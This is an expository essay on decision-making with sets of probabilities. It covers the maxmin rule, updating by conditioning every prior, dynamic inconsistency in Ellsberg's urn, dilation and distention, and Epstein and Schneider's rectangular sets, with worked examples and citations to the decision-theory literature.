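# Updating sets of probabilities: dilation, dynamic inconsistency and rectangularity

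## Sets of probabilities, worst-case choice and why plans can fail

Standard decision theory represents an agent's uncertainty as a single probability distribution over the ways the world could be. The agent calculates each option's expected value, chooses the option with the highest, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule when new information arrives. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have also studied agents whose uncertainty is represented by a set of distributions, mainly because an agent often has too little information to single one out.

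An agent who uses a set of probabilities needs only a rule for comparing options when she faces a one-off choice. A common rule is to judge each option by its lowest expected value across the set. Problems can arise when she makes a plan, learns something and then has to act. The action she planned for exactly this news may no longer look best to her, even though her tastes have not changed.

### Credal sets and the maxmin rule

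A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents an agent's uncertainty. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means it includes every weighted average of its members. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014).

Write C for the set and p(f) for the expected value of an option f under a distribution p. The lower expectation of f is the smallest of these values:

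lower expectation of f = min { p(f) : p in C }

The lower probability of an event is the lower expectation of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. As Grünwald and Halpern note in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014), closed convex sets and lower expectations correspond one to one, so an agent's worst-case valuations of all possible options determine her credal set.

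A maxmin agent chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed minimizing the worst-case loss when the experimenter has no prior distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the maxmin rule from conditions on preferences in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989. They proved that an agent's ranking of options meets these conditions exactly when the maxmin rule reproduces it for some utility function and some closed, convex set of distributions. The ranking determines this set uniquely unless the agent is indifferent among all options.

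Most of Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions are familiar from expected utility theory. The exceptions concern mixtures, which an agent can make by tossing a coin to decide between two options. In expected utility theory, an agent who prefers f to g must also prefer a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, whatever h is. They require this only when h pays the same in every outcome, because an h with varying payoffs may pay more where f pays less, and so hedge f but not g. Hedging of this kind is also why plans can fail. Under a further condition, uncertainty aversion, an agent who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

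### Updating, dynamic consistency and consequentialism

When a maxmin agent observes an event, she needs to update her credal set. Under prior-by-prior updating, also known as the generalized Bayes rule, she conditions every distribution in the set on the event and keeps all the results, leaving out only distributions that gave the event probability zero. Grünwald and Halpern describe this as perhaps the standard way to update, but they hold that no single method is right in general.

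Dynamic consistency requires that the plan an agent ranks best beforehand still ranks best after each observation the plan covers. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) gives everyday examples of violations. A drug regulator publishes an approval rule but then rejects a drug whose trial data satisfy it. A researcher commits to one estimator in a pre-analysis plan but switches to another after seeing how noisy the estimate is.

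In *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020) point out that a dynamically consistent agent can find her best plan by working backwards from the last decision, that information has positive value for her, and that nobody can sell her a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

Some authors apply the requirement to the whole ranking of plans, not only to the best plan. In Epstein and Schneider's version (*Recursive Multiple-Priors*, 2002), if an agent will rank one plan at least as high as another whatever she learns, she must already rank it at least as high before learning anything. Grünwald and Halpern show that one of these two kinds of requirement can hold when the other fails. The urn example below violates both.

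Consequentialism requires that a choice made after an observation ignore what would have happened under a different observation. The economist Mark Machina, quoted in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), compared it to snipping a decision tree just before the current choice and throwing the rest away. A maxmin agent who updates prior by prior satisfies this requirement because her conditioned distributions give no weight to excluded outcomes and her new set depends only on the old set and the event.

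### Why a single distribution never meets the conflict

An agent with one distribution p who updates by Bayes' rule satisfies both requirements automatically. For any event E, expected value splits into a part from E and a part from the rest:

p(f) = p(E) · p(f | E) + p(not E) · p(f | not E)

Take two plans f and g that differ only in what the agent does after E. Their second terms are equal and cancel:

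p(f) − p(g) = p(E) · [ p(f | E) − p(g | E) ]

Since p(E) is positive, both differences have the same sign, so the plan that is better beforehand is also better after E. The payoffs outside E don't affect the comparison.

Conversely, an agent who maximizes expected value before and after receiving news is dynamically consistent only if she updates by Bayes' rule, given some subjective view of how the news comes about. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) presents this result as the standard justification for Bayesian updating in economics.

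A minimum over a set does not split this way. The distribution that gives f its lowest expected payoff overall may differ from the one that does so given E, and the worst distribution for f may differ from the worst one for g. In general, the minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima. The gap between them can be large for one plan and zero for another, so payoffs that the two plans share outside E can affect which plan ranks higher.

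### The urn

Daniel Ellsberg's three-colour urn of 1961 shows how plans can fail if we add a step in which the agent learns something between the draw and the bet. A third of the balls are red, and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. If t is the probability of green, then blue has probability 2/3 − t, and the credal set contains one distribution for each t from 0 to 2/3.

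The agent will learn whether the ball is green. If it is, she receives 1. If it is not, she bets on red or on blue, and wins 1 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong.

Beforehand, the plan "blue" pays off if the ball is blue or green. These colours make up two thirds of the urn whatever t is, so the plan is worth 2/3 under every distribution in the set. The plan "red" pays off if the ball is red or green, which has probability 1/3 + t. This falls to 1/3 if the urn contains no green balls. A maxmin agent therefore plans to bet on blue.

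Suppose she now learns that the ball is not green. Conditioning gives red the probability (1/3)/(1 − t). This is 1/3 if there are no green balls and 1 if there are no blue ones. A bet on red thus guarantees 1/3, while a bet on blue guarantees 0, and she switches to red. Her probability for red was exactly 1/3 before the news and now covers the whole interval from 1/3 to 1. (This is not yet dilation, in which the range widens whatever the agent learns: had the ball been green, the probability of red would have been exactly 0.)

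If she may randomize, she does better still by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two bets. This gives her an even chance of winning under every distribution, and no other mixture guarantees as much. It also departs from the plan, because beforehand the coin toss guaranteed only a 1/2 chance of winning, while betting on blue guaranteed 2/3.

| Plan after "not green" | Value beforehand | Guaranteed beforehand | Value after "not green" | Guaranteed afterwards |
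|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on blue | 2/3 | 2/3 | (2/3 − t)/(1 − t) | 0 |
| Bet on red | 1/3 + t | 1/3 | (1/3)/(1 − t) | 1/3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 + t/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For any fixed t, the ranking of blue and red never changes, because the difference between blue and red is 1/3 − t beforehand and (1/3 − t)/(1 − t) afterwards, and these have the same sign. An agent who was sure of the urn's composition would therefore stick to her plan.

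The change comes from the worst case for blue. Beforehand, the blue plan pays 1 on both blue and green, so having fewer blue balls doesn't matter because green balls replace them. After "not green", the worst case is an urn with no blue balls, where the blue plan earns 0. In terms of the split above, the blue plan earns 2/3 − t from the non-green outcomes and t from green. Each part has a minimum of 0, but their sum is always 2/3. The red plan earns 1/3 from the non-green outcomes and t from green, so the minimum of the sum equals the sum of the minima.

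The agent also reverses her plan when the range for t is narrower. Epstein and Schneider use the same urn with the probabilities of blue and green each between 1/6 and 1/2, and Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use a version with a range from 1/4 to 5/12. The reversal occurs in both. More generally, suppose each probability lies between a and 2/3 − a, with a below 1/3. The blue plan still guarantees 2/3 beforehand, against 1/3 + a for red. After "not green", red guarantees (1/3)/(1 − a) and blue guarantees a/(1/3 + a). Red's guarantee is higher exactly when (a − 1/3)² is greater than 0, which holds for every a below 1/3. The reversal therefore occurs however narrow the range is, unless it is a single point.

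Grünwald and Halpern explain such reversals as a change of game. In both games, a bookie who wants the agent to lose picks a distribution from the set. If the bookie has to pick before the observation, the maxmin plan is an equilibrium strategy for the agent. If the bookie picks after it, equilibrium play agrees with conditioning every distribution. In the urn example, the second bookie would set t at 1/3, which makes red and blue equally likely, and the agent would toss her coin. An agent who makes the maxmin plan and then abandons it after conditioning has switched from the first game to the second. The first game seems a more natural description of an urn that someone filled before the draw, which counts in favour of the original plan.

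### A conflict that other updating rules share

Maximum likelihood updating is an alternative to prior-by-prior updating. The agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event the highest probability, and conditions those on the event. After "not green" she keeps only the distribution with t = 0. Blue then has probability 2/3, so she carries out her plan.

But if she receives 0 instead of 1 when the ball is green, the red plan guarantees 1/3 and the blue plan guarantees 0, so she plans to bet on red. After "not green", maximum likelihood updating again leaves her with t = 0, and she switches to blue. Hanany and Klibanoff compared the two versions of the problem and found that each established updating rule they considered led to a reversal in at least one.

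The reason is the same whatever the rule. Once the agent learns "not green", the two versions have the same possible colours, bets and prizes, so a consequentialist agent has to choose the same way in both. But her best plan was to bet on blue in one version and red in the other. Each plan was strictly better than every alternative, including deciding by coin toss, so she must break at least one of the two plans.

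This pair of plans is the pattern that Ellsberg described. No single distribution supports it, because one plan requires red to be more probable than blue and the other requires the opposite. It also violates Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which payoffs that two options share should not affect their ranking. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that the pattern itself is the mistake. In their view, people have a habit that serves them well when an opponent can manipulate the odds, and they apply it to urns where nobody can.

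In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a 2009 reply to them, Siniscalchi argues that no basic standard of rationality requires everyone to share their discomfort. He agrees that consequentialism and dynamic consistency together are equivalent to the sure-thing principle combined with ordinary conditioning, so anyone who gives up the sure-thing principle must relax consequentialism, dynamic consistency or both.

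An agent who wants to keep choosing by the worst case over a set must therefore give something up. She can give up dynamic consistency by conditioning every distribution and accepting that some plans will fail. She can restrict which credal sets are allowed, as Epstein and Schneider do with their rectangular sets, so that the conflict does not arise for a given order of learning. Or she can give up consequentialism and let the payoff she would have received for a green ball still count after she learns that the ball is not green. Hanany and Klibanoff do this by letting the choice problem determine which distributions the agent updates. Infra-Bayesianism, a more recent theory of learning with sets of distributions, does it by storing the value of excluded outcomes in objects called a-measures.

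## Conditioning every probability in the set, and the problem of dilation

The simplest response to the conflict is to keep prior-by-prior updating and accept that some plans will fail. The agent may start from any credal set, and after an observation she can ignore the outcomes it excluded. There are good arguments for the rule, but it can make her estimates less precise whatever she learns, which many statisticians and philosophers find hard to accept.

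### The case for the rule

A Bayesian could hold any distribution in a credal set. If the agent knew which one to rely on, she would condition it on the evidence. Since she doesn't know, she has no obvious reason to treat any of them differently, which suggests conditioning them all. This approach is still in use. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025) analyses a deep learning method that applies Bayes' rule to every pairing of an extreme prior with an extreme likelihood.

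The statistician Peter Walley defended the rule in 1991 with an argument about coherent betting prices. Suppose that before an observation the agent agrees to buy an option f at a price m, on the understanding that the deal is off if event E does not happen. Under a distribution p that gives E positive probability, the deal has expected value

p(E) · [ p(f | E) − m ]

This is at least zero under every distribution in her set exactly when m is no higher than the smallest value of p(f | E). So the most she would pay for f on condition that E happens is the lower expectation of f after prior-by-prior updating on E. Under any other rule, her price for some option after E happened would differ from the price she had already set on condition of E.

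Walley's argument concerns called-off deals, which pay nothing outside E and so cannot be hedged by payoffs there. It therefore does not cover plans like the bet on blue in Ellsberg's urn, which also pays if the ball is green.

In *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grove and Halpern (2009, first published in 1998) look for axioms that justify conditioning every probability in the set. They start from a result by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who showed that conditioning is the only way to update a single distribution that meets two conditions: the observed event must end up with probability 1, and describing the same situation in finer or coarser detail must not change the result.

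The two conditions allow very different rules for updating sets of distributions. Grove and Halpern list seven, including conditioning and maximum likelihood updating. Another discards everything the agent believed and returns every distribution that gives the observed event probability 1. They need seven postulates to single out conditioning. One requires that learning B and then C have the same effect as learning both at once, which excludes maximum likelihood updating. Another requires that updating a set be the same as updating each member separately and pooling the results. The last limits how far an event's new probability can exceed its conditional probability. Without it, the postulates would allow one other rule, which keeps only the distributions that already gave the observed event probability 1.

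Grove and Halpern call their own postulates less compelling than van Fraassen's, and Grünwald and Halpern repeat that judgement. The pooling postulate comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the dispute is about whether the agent should update each distribution without regard to the others.

### Dilation in two coin tosses

A partition is a list of possible observations of which exactly one will occur. It dilates an event A if, for every observation B on the list,

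lower P(A | B) < lower P(A) ≤ upper P(A) < upper P(A | B)

where lower P is the lower probability and upper P is its counterpart, the largest probability in the credal set. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, call this strict dilation. They also use the word for a weaker case, in which each observation moves at least one end of the range outwards and neither end inwards.

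The standard example is Walley's. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. Let p be the probability that both tosses land heads. Since each toss is fair, p fixes the probabilities of the other three outcomes, and it can take any value from 0 to 1/2.

| | Second toss heads | Second toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss heads | p | 1/2 − p |
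| First toss tails | 1/2 − p | p |

The probability that the second toss lands heads is p + (1/2 − p), which is 1/2 whatever p is. It becomes 2p if the agent sees heads on the first toss and 1 − 2p if she sees tails. Both expressions take every value from 0 to 1 as p runs from 0 to 1/2, so her exact estimate widens to that whole range whichever result she sees.

No single distribution in the set behaves like this. With p = 0.4, for example, the probability of heads on the second toss rises to 0.8 after heads and falls to 0.2 after tails, and the average is still 1/2. The whole set spreads out after either result because the distributions that give the lowest and highest probabilities swap. The lowest probability comes from p = 0 after heads, where the second toss always differs from the first, and from p = 1/2 after tails, where the two always match.

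### Paying not to know

Suppose the agent can choose between a bet that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads and a sure payment of 0.4. Before the first toss, she values the bet at 0.5, so she prefers it. After she sees the first toss, the bet's guaranteed expected value is 0, so she takes the 0.4, whichever way the coin landed. If she foresees this, she would pay up to 0.1 to avoid seeing the first toss. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, report that Kadane and colleagues call such a payment "negative tuition".

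If she does not foresee the switch, she can make trades that are certain to lose money. She starts with the sure 0.4 and pays 0.05 to exchange it for the bet. After the first toss she pays another 0.05 to swap back, and ends with 0.3 however the coins land.

A Bayesian never has a reason to refuse free information. The statistician I. J. Good made the point in a short article of 1967, though Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, note that Savage had already proved it and that Frank Ramsey had the idea in unpublished work. For an agent with one distribution p and a fixed list of options,

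value of choosing now = max over f of p(f)

value of choosing after looking = sum over E of p(E) · [ max over f of p(f | E) ]

The second value is at least as large as the first, because she could ignore what she sees and pick the same option after every observation, which would give her p(f).

The maxmin agent could do the same. Betting on a second head whatever she sees is still worth 0.5 to her beforehand, but she won't follow that policy, because after the first toss she ranks her options by a worst case that depends on what she saw. Under every distribution in her set, her actual policy is worth 0.4 and always betting is worth 0.5, so looking makes her worse off whichever distribution is correct.

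Wasserman and Seidenfeld state the principle that an agent should reject a deal now if she would reject it by some fixed margin after every possible observation. Dilation always violates this principle. In this case, she will pay 0.5 for the bet before the first toss, but not even 0.01 after either result. Walley treats violations of the corresponding principle for deals she would accept after every observation as incoherent. Wasserman and Seidenfeld find it curious that he does not object to dilation on the same grounds.

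### When dilation happens

*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) was the first systematic study of dilation. Its conditions for dilation, which Wasserman and Seidenfeld review in the later paper, concern whether the event A and the observation B are positively or negatively correlated under the distributions in the set.

If dilation occurs, any distribution that gives A its lowest probability after B makes the two negatively correlated, because p(A | B) then equals lower P(A | B), which is below lower P(A) and therefore below p(A). By the same reasoning, any distribution that gives A its highest probability after B makes the two positively correlated. A convex set that contains distributions of both kinds also contains the mixtures between them, and the correlation passes through zero across those mixtures. So the set must include a distribution under which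 A and B are independent. In the two-toss example, that distribution is p = 1/4.

These conditions are necessary for dilation but not sufficient. Dilation is guaranteed if, for every observation, A and the observation are negatively correlated under some distribution that gives A its lowest initial probability and positively correlated under some distribution that gives A its highest. The two-toss example meets this condition because every distribution gives heads on the second toss the same initial probability, and p can be above or below 1/4.

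Wasserman and Seidenfeld gave an exact condition for dilation when the partition has two possible observations. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, proposed one for partitions in general. It requires that, for each observation, the event and the observation are negatively correlated under every distribution that puts the event's conditional probability close to its lowest value, and positively correlated under every distribution that puts it close to its highest. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that this condition does not guarantee dilation. They built a set that meets the condition and in which the probability of an event initially runs from 1/4 to 5/8. After one of the two observations it runs from 3/11 to 5/6, which is not dilation because the lower end has risen.

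Dilation is also hard to avoid. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that if an agent has an imprecise probability for some event, and that probability never reaches 0 or 1, then adding independent tosses of suitable coins produces dilation. For example, suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and tosses a fair coin, and a bet wins if the coin lands heads and the ball is green, or tails and the ball is not green. With t again the probability of green, the bet wins with probability t/2 + (1 − t)/2, which is 1/2. After heads, its probability is t, which ranges from 0 to 2/3, and after tails it is 1 − t, which ranges from 1/3 to 1. An agent who could have a sure 0.4 instead would again prefer the bet before the toss and the 0.4 after either result.

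A small set is no protection. Statisticians who want to check how far a conclusion depends on one distribution often mix it with every other possible distribution, giving the others a small total weight. If the original distribution is continuous, some event dilates however small that weight is. What matters is the shape of the set. Among a broad class of sets built around the uniform distribution, Wasserman and Seidenfeld report, only one kind is immune: the sets that contain every density whose highest value is at most a fixed multiple of its lowest. (Rectangular sets cannot strictly dilate under the observations they are built for, since each lower probability is then an average of lower conditional probabilities.)

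Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman later measured the size of dilation. For each possible observation, their measure, as Pedersen and Wheeler describe it, adds up how far the two ends of the range move outwards, and it then takes the smallest total. It equals 1, the largest possible value, for the two tosses and 2/3 for the urn with the coin. A positive value does not guarantee dilation, because one end may move outwards by more than the other moves inwards. They also showed that dilation appears asymptotically in certain robust Bayesian models, and worked out its rate.

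It is less clear how often dilation affects the questions people care about. In 1994 Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of its frequency, but they could point to a few real cases, including an expert system whose designers suggested not gathering the information that caused the dilation.

### Is dilation a defect?

Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation refutes the idea of representing belief by sets of probabilities. In his example, an agent knows that one coin is fair and knows nothing about the bias of a second. Someone tosses both out of her sight and tells her only whether the results match. White thinks this can't teach her anything about the first coin, since she has no idea how the second one landed. Yet if b is the second coin's probability of heads, the probability that the first coin landed heads becomes b when she hears "match" and 1 − b when she hears "no match", so her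 estimate of 1/2 dilates either way. Scott Sturgeon is more sympathetic to indeterminate belief, but he too doubts that sets of probabilities can model it.

James Joyce replied that the announcement is "highly evidentially relevant" to the first coin. Once the agent knows that the results match, "the first coin landed heads" and "the second coin landed heads" are either both true or both false, so she can't be sure of the odds of one and ignorant about the other. Although the tosses are independent of each other, the announcement is independent of the first toss only if b is 1/2. An agent who keeps her estimate at 1/2 is in effect treating the second coin as fair without evidence that it is.

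Pedersen and Wheeler think that both sides confuse different kinds of independence. With a single distribution, learning B leaves the estimate of A unchanged exactly when the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. This equivalence fails for sets of distributions, where the range for A can stay the same after learning B even though A and B are correlated under some of the distributions. B can also be irrelevant to A while A is relevant to B. They argue that White wrongly infers full independence from irrelevance, and that Joyce wrongly supposes that the logic of imprecise probability forces the estimate to dilate, when a modeller who judges the announcement irrelevant could build that judgement into the set.

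Joyce seems to be right, though, about an agent who updates prior by prior. If every distribution in her set makes the first coin fair and the tosses independent, conditioning each one gives the first coin a probability of b, so her probabilities for the first coin now span the same range as b. To avoid this, she would have to change the set or override the updating rule.

Constantinos Goutis defended dilation on similar grounds in a comment printed with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper. In his view, conditioning creates no new uncertainty. The agent was always ignorant of how the two events were related, and an exact probability for one of them hid this until she observed the other.

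These replies explain why the range widens, but the agent can still be worse off for looking. Pedersen and Wheeler report that Seidenfeld would sooner reject the maxmin rule than reject dilation. One alternative, Levi's rule, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. After either result of the first toss, it would still allow the agent to take the bet on a second head, but it would also allow her to take the 0.4. Replacing the maxmin rule is little help to someone who wants to keep choosing by the worst case.

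The problem of dilation also depends heavily on what the set represents. Wasserman and Seidenfeld distinguish an agent who has a single distribution but has not finished working it out from one whose beliefs are indeterminate. The first agent can reduce dilation by thinking further, but the second has no more precise distribution to work out. Wasserman himself considered the resulting violations of their principle unacceptable.

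### Distention: a different kind of spread

Dilation concerns the probability of one event. Stewart and Nielsen ask whether the whole set can spread out after every observation, and call such spreading distention. They measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event, and the size of a set by the greatest distance between two of its members. A partition distends the set if conditioning on each observation in the partition increases the set's size.

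Neither dilation nor distension implies the other. In the two-toss example, the set dilates without distending. Before the first toss, the distribution with p = 0 assigns probability 1 to the results differing, and the one with p = 1/2 assigns probability 1 to their matching. The distance between them is therefore already 1, the maximum, and it is still 1 afterwards. This fits Goutis's account, since the distributions disagreed from the start and the first toss only turned that into disagreement about the second.

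Stewart and Nielsen illustrate the opposite case with two distributions over four outcomes. The first gives them probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and the second 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The distance between the distributions is 1/10. It grows to 1/6 if the agent learns that one of the first two outcomes occurred, and to 3/28 if she learns that one of the last two did. Yet no partition of these outcomes dilates any event.

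The distinction affects what dilation means for learning in the long run. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under mild assumptions, Bayesians who see the same evidence almost surely come to agree. They measured agreement by the distance that Stewart and Nielsen use, and dilation need not increase that distance, although several authors have presented dilation as the opposite of Blackwell and Dubins's result.

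### Planning around the switch

An agent who expects to abandon her plans can take that into account by working backward from the last decision. She works out what she will choose there given her updated set, treats that choice as fixed, and moves back to the decision before it. At the first decision, she uses her initial credal set to compare only the plans she will carry out. Economists call this consistent planning, and Siniscalchi has developed it for agents who use sets of probabilities.

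Such an agent is safe from the sure loss described above. If she can't avoid seeing the first toss, she foresees that she would pay to enter the bet and then pay again to leave it, so she keeps her 0.4. She still misses a bet that was worth 0.5 to her, unless she can commit in advance or avoid seeing the toss.

She loses more with Ellsberg's urn. Because she foresees that she will switch to red, she rules out the plan to bet on blue, which guarantees 2/3. The plan she will carry out guarantees 1/3 beforehand, or 1/2 if she can toss a coin between the two colours. She would therefore pay up to 1/3 of the prize to bind herself to blue, or up to 1/6 if the coin is available. Refusing to hear whether the ball is green would work just as well, because she can bet on blue at once and still receive 1 if the ball is green.

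The value of a problem to her thus depends on when she has to choose. Pedersen and Wheeler note that an agent with one distribution can legitimately replace a series of choices with a single choice of plan, but an agent with a set of distributions cannot.

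## Enlarging the set until plans hold: rectangularity

An agent who expects to switch and plans for it still gives up the bet on blue. Another remedy keeps the maxmin rule and prior-by-prior updating but changes her initial credal set so that she never wants to switch. Epstein and Schneider worked out which sets have this property.

### Five axioms and a theorem

They asked whether a model of choice over time could rest on axioms, as expected utility does, and still allow for ambiguity aversion, the preference for known over unknown probabilities that Ellsberg's urn brings out. Their agent moves through an event tree, which fixes in advance what she can learn and when. At every point of the tree she ranks plans that pay out over several periods. Five axioms govern these rankings:

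- Conditional preference requires that her ranking depend only on what she has learned and on what the plans pay from then on. This is consequentialism.
- Multiple priors requires that her ranking at each point meet Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions, so that she follows the maxmin rule there.
- Risk preference requires that her ranking of lotteries with known odds stay the same whatever has happened and however much time has passed.
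- Dynamic consistency requires that her ranking at each point agree with the rankings she will have one period later.
- Full support requires that she treat every event in the tree as possible.

Epstein and Schneider regard risk preference as uncontroversial and assume full support only for simplicity. They assume dynamic consistency to see whether it singles out an updating rule for sets of distributions, as it does for a single distribution.

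The five axioms hold exactly when the agent has a closed, convex credal set that is rectangular relative to the tree, updates it by conditioning every distribution in it, and values each plan by its lowest expected discounted utility over the set. Her rankings determine the set uniquely. So an agent who follows the maxmin rule at every point of a fixed tree is dynamically consistent if and only if her set is rectangular and she updates it prior by prior.

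Sarin and Wakker had already observed in 1998, in a narrower setting, that a rectangular set implies dynamic consistency. Wakai independently found a characterization similar to the full theorem while studying when agents whose beliefs are sets of distributions have no reason to trade with each other.

### How to build a rectangular set

Suppose the agent will learn whether an event E happened. Her set is rectangular if it contains every combination

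a · p₁ + (1 − a) · p₂

where a is a probability that some distribution in the set gives to E, p₁ is some distribution in the set conditioned on E, and p₂ is some distribution in the set conditioned on "not E". Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, state the condition in this form. If all three ingredients come from the same distribution, the combination is just that distribution again. Rectangularity also requires the combinations whose ingredients come from different distributions.

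For a longer tree, the modeller specifies a set of probabilities for the next step at each point. She then works back from the end of the tree to the root, combining every next-step distribution with every selection from the sets that follow it. Any choice of next-step sets produces exactly one rectangular set, so rectangularity does not restrict what the agent may believe about the next step. If the modeller takes the next-step probabilities from a set that is not rectangular, the same procedure produces that set's rectangular hull.

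The agent can calculate values backwards in the same way:

value now = u(payoff now) + β · min over m of [ sum over E of m(E) · value after E ]

Here u is her utility function, β her discount factor, E runs over the possible next observations and m over the next-step set. A plan's instructions after E affect its value now only through its value after E, and raising that later value never lowers the value now. A plan that is best after every observation is therefore also best beforehand. The minimum splits into separate parts here because the set contains a case that combines the worst case after E with the worst case after "not E".

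### The hull of the urn set

In Ellsberg's urn, the probability g of green runs from 0 to 2/3, and the probability r of red given "not green" runs from 1/3 to 1. In the original set each value of g comes with one value of r, because both depend on the number of green balls. The hull contains every pair:

P(green) = g, P(red) = (1 − g) · r, P(blue) = (1 − g) · (1 − r)

The blue plan pays unless the ball is red, so its worst case is g = 0 and r = 1. The probability of green, g, comes from an urn with no green balls, and the conditional probability of red, r, comes from an urn with no blue balls. Together they describe an urn with only red balls. The worst case for the red plan is g = 0 and r = 1/3.

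| Plan after "not green" | Guaranteed beforehand, original set | Guaranteed beforehand, hull | Guaranteed after "not green", either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on blue | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The agent now plans to bet on red, or to toss the coin if that is allowed, and she carries out her plan. Unlike an agent who keeps the original set and plans with her later switch in mind, she would pay nothing to commit herself to betting on blue, because she no longer sees any value in that plan.

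Only one guarantee in the table changed, the 2/3 for blue, which did not depend on the unknown mix of colours. The probability of red was exactly 1/3 and now ranges from 1/9 to 1.

Enlarging the set also affects simpler bets. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, compare a bet on red with a bet against red. Under the original set, these win with probability 1/3 and 2/3. Under the hull, their minimum probabilities of winning are 1/9 and 0, so the agent prefers to bet on red, even though she knows that two thirds of the balls are not red.

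The distortion is milder in Epstein and Schneider's version, where blue and green each have a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. (Strictly, their theorem covers only this version, because it assumes full support, which rules out urns with no blue or no green balls.) The hull then gives red a probability between 1/5 and 5/9, and the agent still prefers to bet against red. But the blue plan's guarantee falls from 2/3 to 4/9, below the red plan's 1/2.

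### Why a rectangular set cannot strictly dilate

The proof applies the formula for values to a bet on an event A:

1. If the set is rectangular, lower P(A) = min over m of [ sum over E of m(E) · lower P(A | E) ].
2. So lower P(A) is a weighted average of the conditional lower probabilities.
3. An average cannot be higher than every number in it, so at least one lower P(A | E) is no lower than lower P(A), whereas strict dilation requires all of them to be lower.

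For a set that is not rectangular, lower P(A) can exceed this minimum, which leaves room for dilation.

The proof covers only the observations in the tree, and the agent's estimates do not become more precise. In the two-toss example, the probability of heads on the second toss ranges from 0 to 1 in the hull even before the first toss.

### Where rectangular sets arise naturally

Epstein and Schneider discuss the urn in a section on the limits of their approach. They find the preference for the blue plan intuitive and acknowledge that the hull reverses it. They conclude that "in some settings, ambiguity may render dynamic consistency problematic". They attribute the problem to choices that depend on more than the next observation will reveal. In the urn example, the agent bets on the ball's colour but learns from the announcement only whether it is green.

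They see no such difficulty in many models used in economics and finance. In one example, a quantity moves up or down by one each period, and the agent puts the probability of a move up between (1 − k)/2 and (1 + k)/2, whatever has happened so far. Since she describes her uncertainty one step at a time, her set is rectangular from the start. In another example, the range of probabilities widens after surprising observations and then narrows gradually. They add that a modeller who drops dynamic consistency needs another assumption about how the agent resolves the conflict between her earlier and later preferences.

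The first example depends on how the agent understands her ignorance. Suppose k = 0.2, so the range is 0.4 to 0.6, and she thinks the probability p of a move up is unknown but the same every period. A bet that the first two moves go the same way then wins with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 1/2. With the rectangular set, the probability can change after the first move in whichever direction hurts her, so the lowest probability of winning is only 0.4.

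Researchers in operations research and machine learning also assume rectangularity in robust Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, knows only a set of possible transition probabilities, and wants the policy with the best worst-case return. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that finding this policy is NP-hard for general sets, even convex ones, and *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives this as the reason why rectangularity is a common assumption. In the "s-rectangular" version, which *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) studies, the probabilities at one state don't constrain those at another, so an algorithm can work state by state. The drawback is that the worst case can occur in every state at once. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*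 (2026), an introduction to the field, also covers sets that relax the assumption, including "lightning does not strike twice" sets, in which only a limited number of states can depart from their normal probabilities, and the broader class of k-rectangular sets.

### What the added distributions mean

The hull of the urn set includes an urn full of red balls, even though the agent knows the urn is not all red. Epstein and Schneider respond by separating the distributions she considers possible from the larger set that represents her preferences. The larger set also reflects how she reasons, in particular that she works backwards through the tree. The hull is the smallest enlargement that allows for this reasoning, and it leaves her next-step probabilities unchanged.

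This means she need not believe in the red urn, but it also weakens the argument for choosing by the worst case. The maxmin rule is attractive because it protects her against distributions that might be correct. It is harder to see why she should give up a guaranteed 2/3 to protect herself against a distribution she has ruled out.

The set also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If the announcement were about whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular, since red has probability 1/3 and the split between blue and green is unrestricted. Epstein and Schneider point out that the hull they built for the announcement about green is not rectangular for the announcement about red. So for the same urn, the agent's probability for red is exactly 1/3 if the announcement is about red, but ranges from 1/9 to 1 if it is about green.

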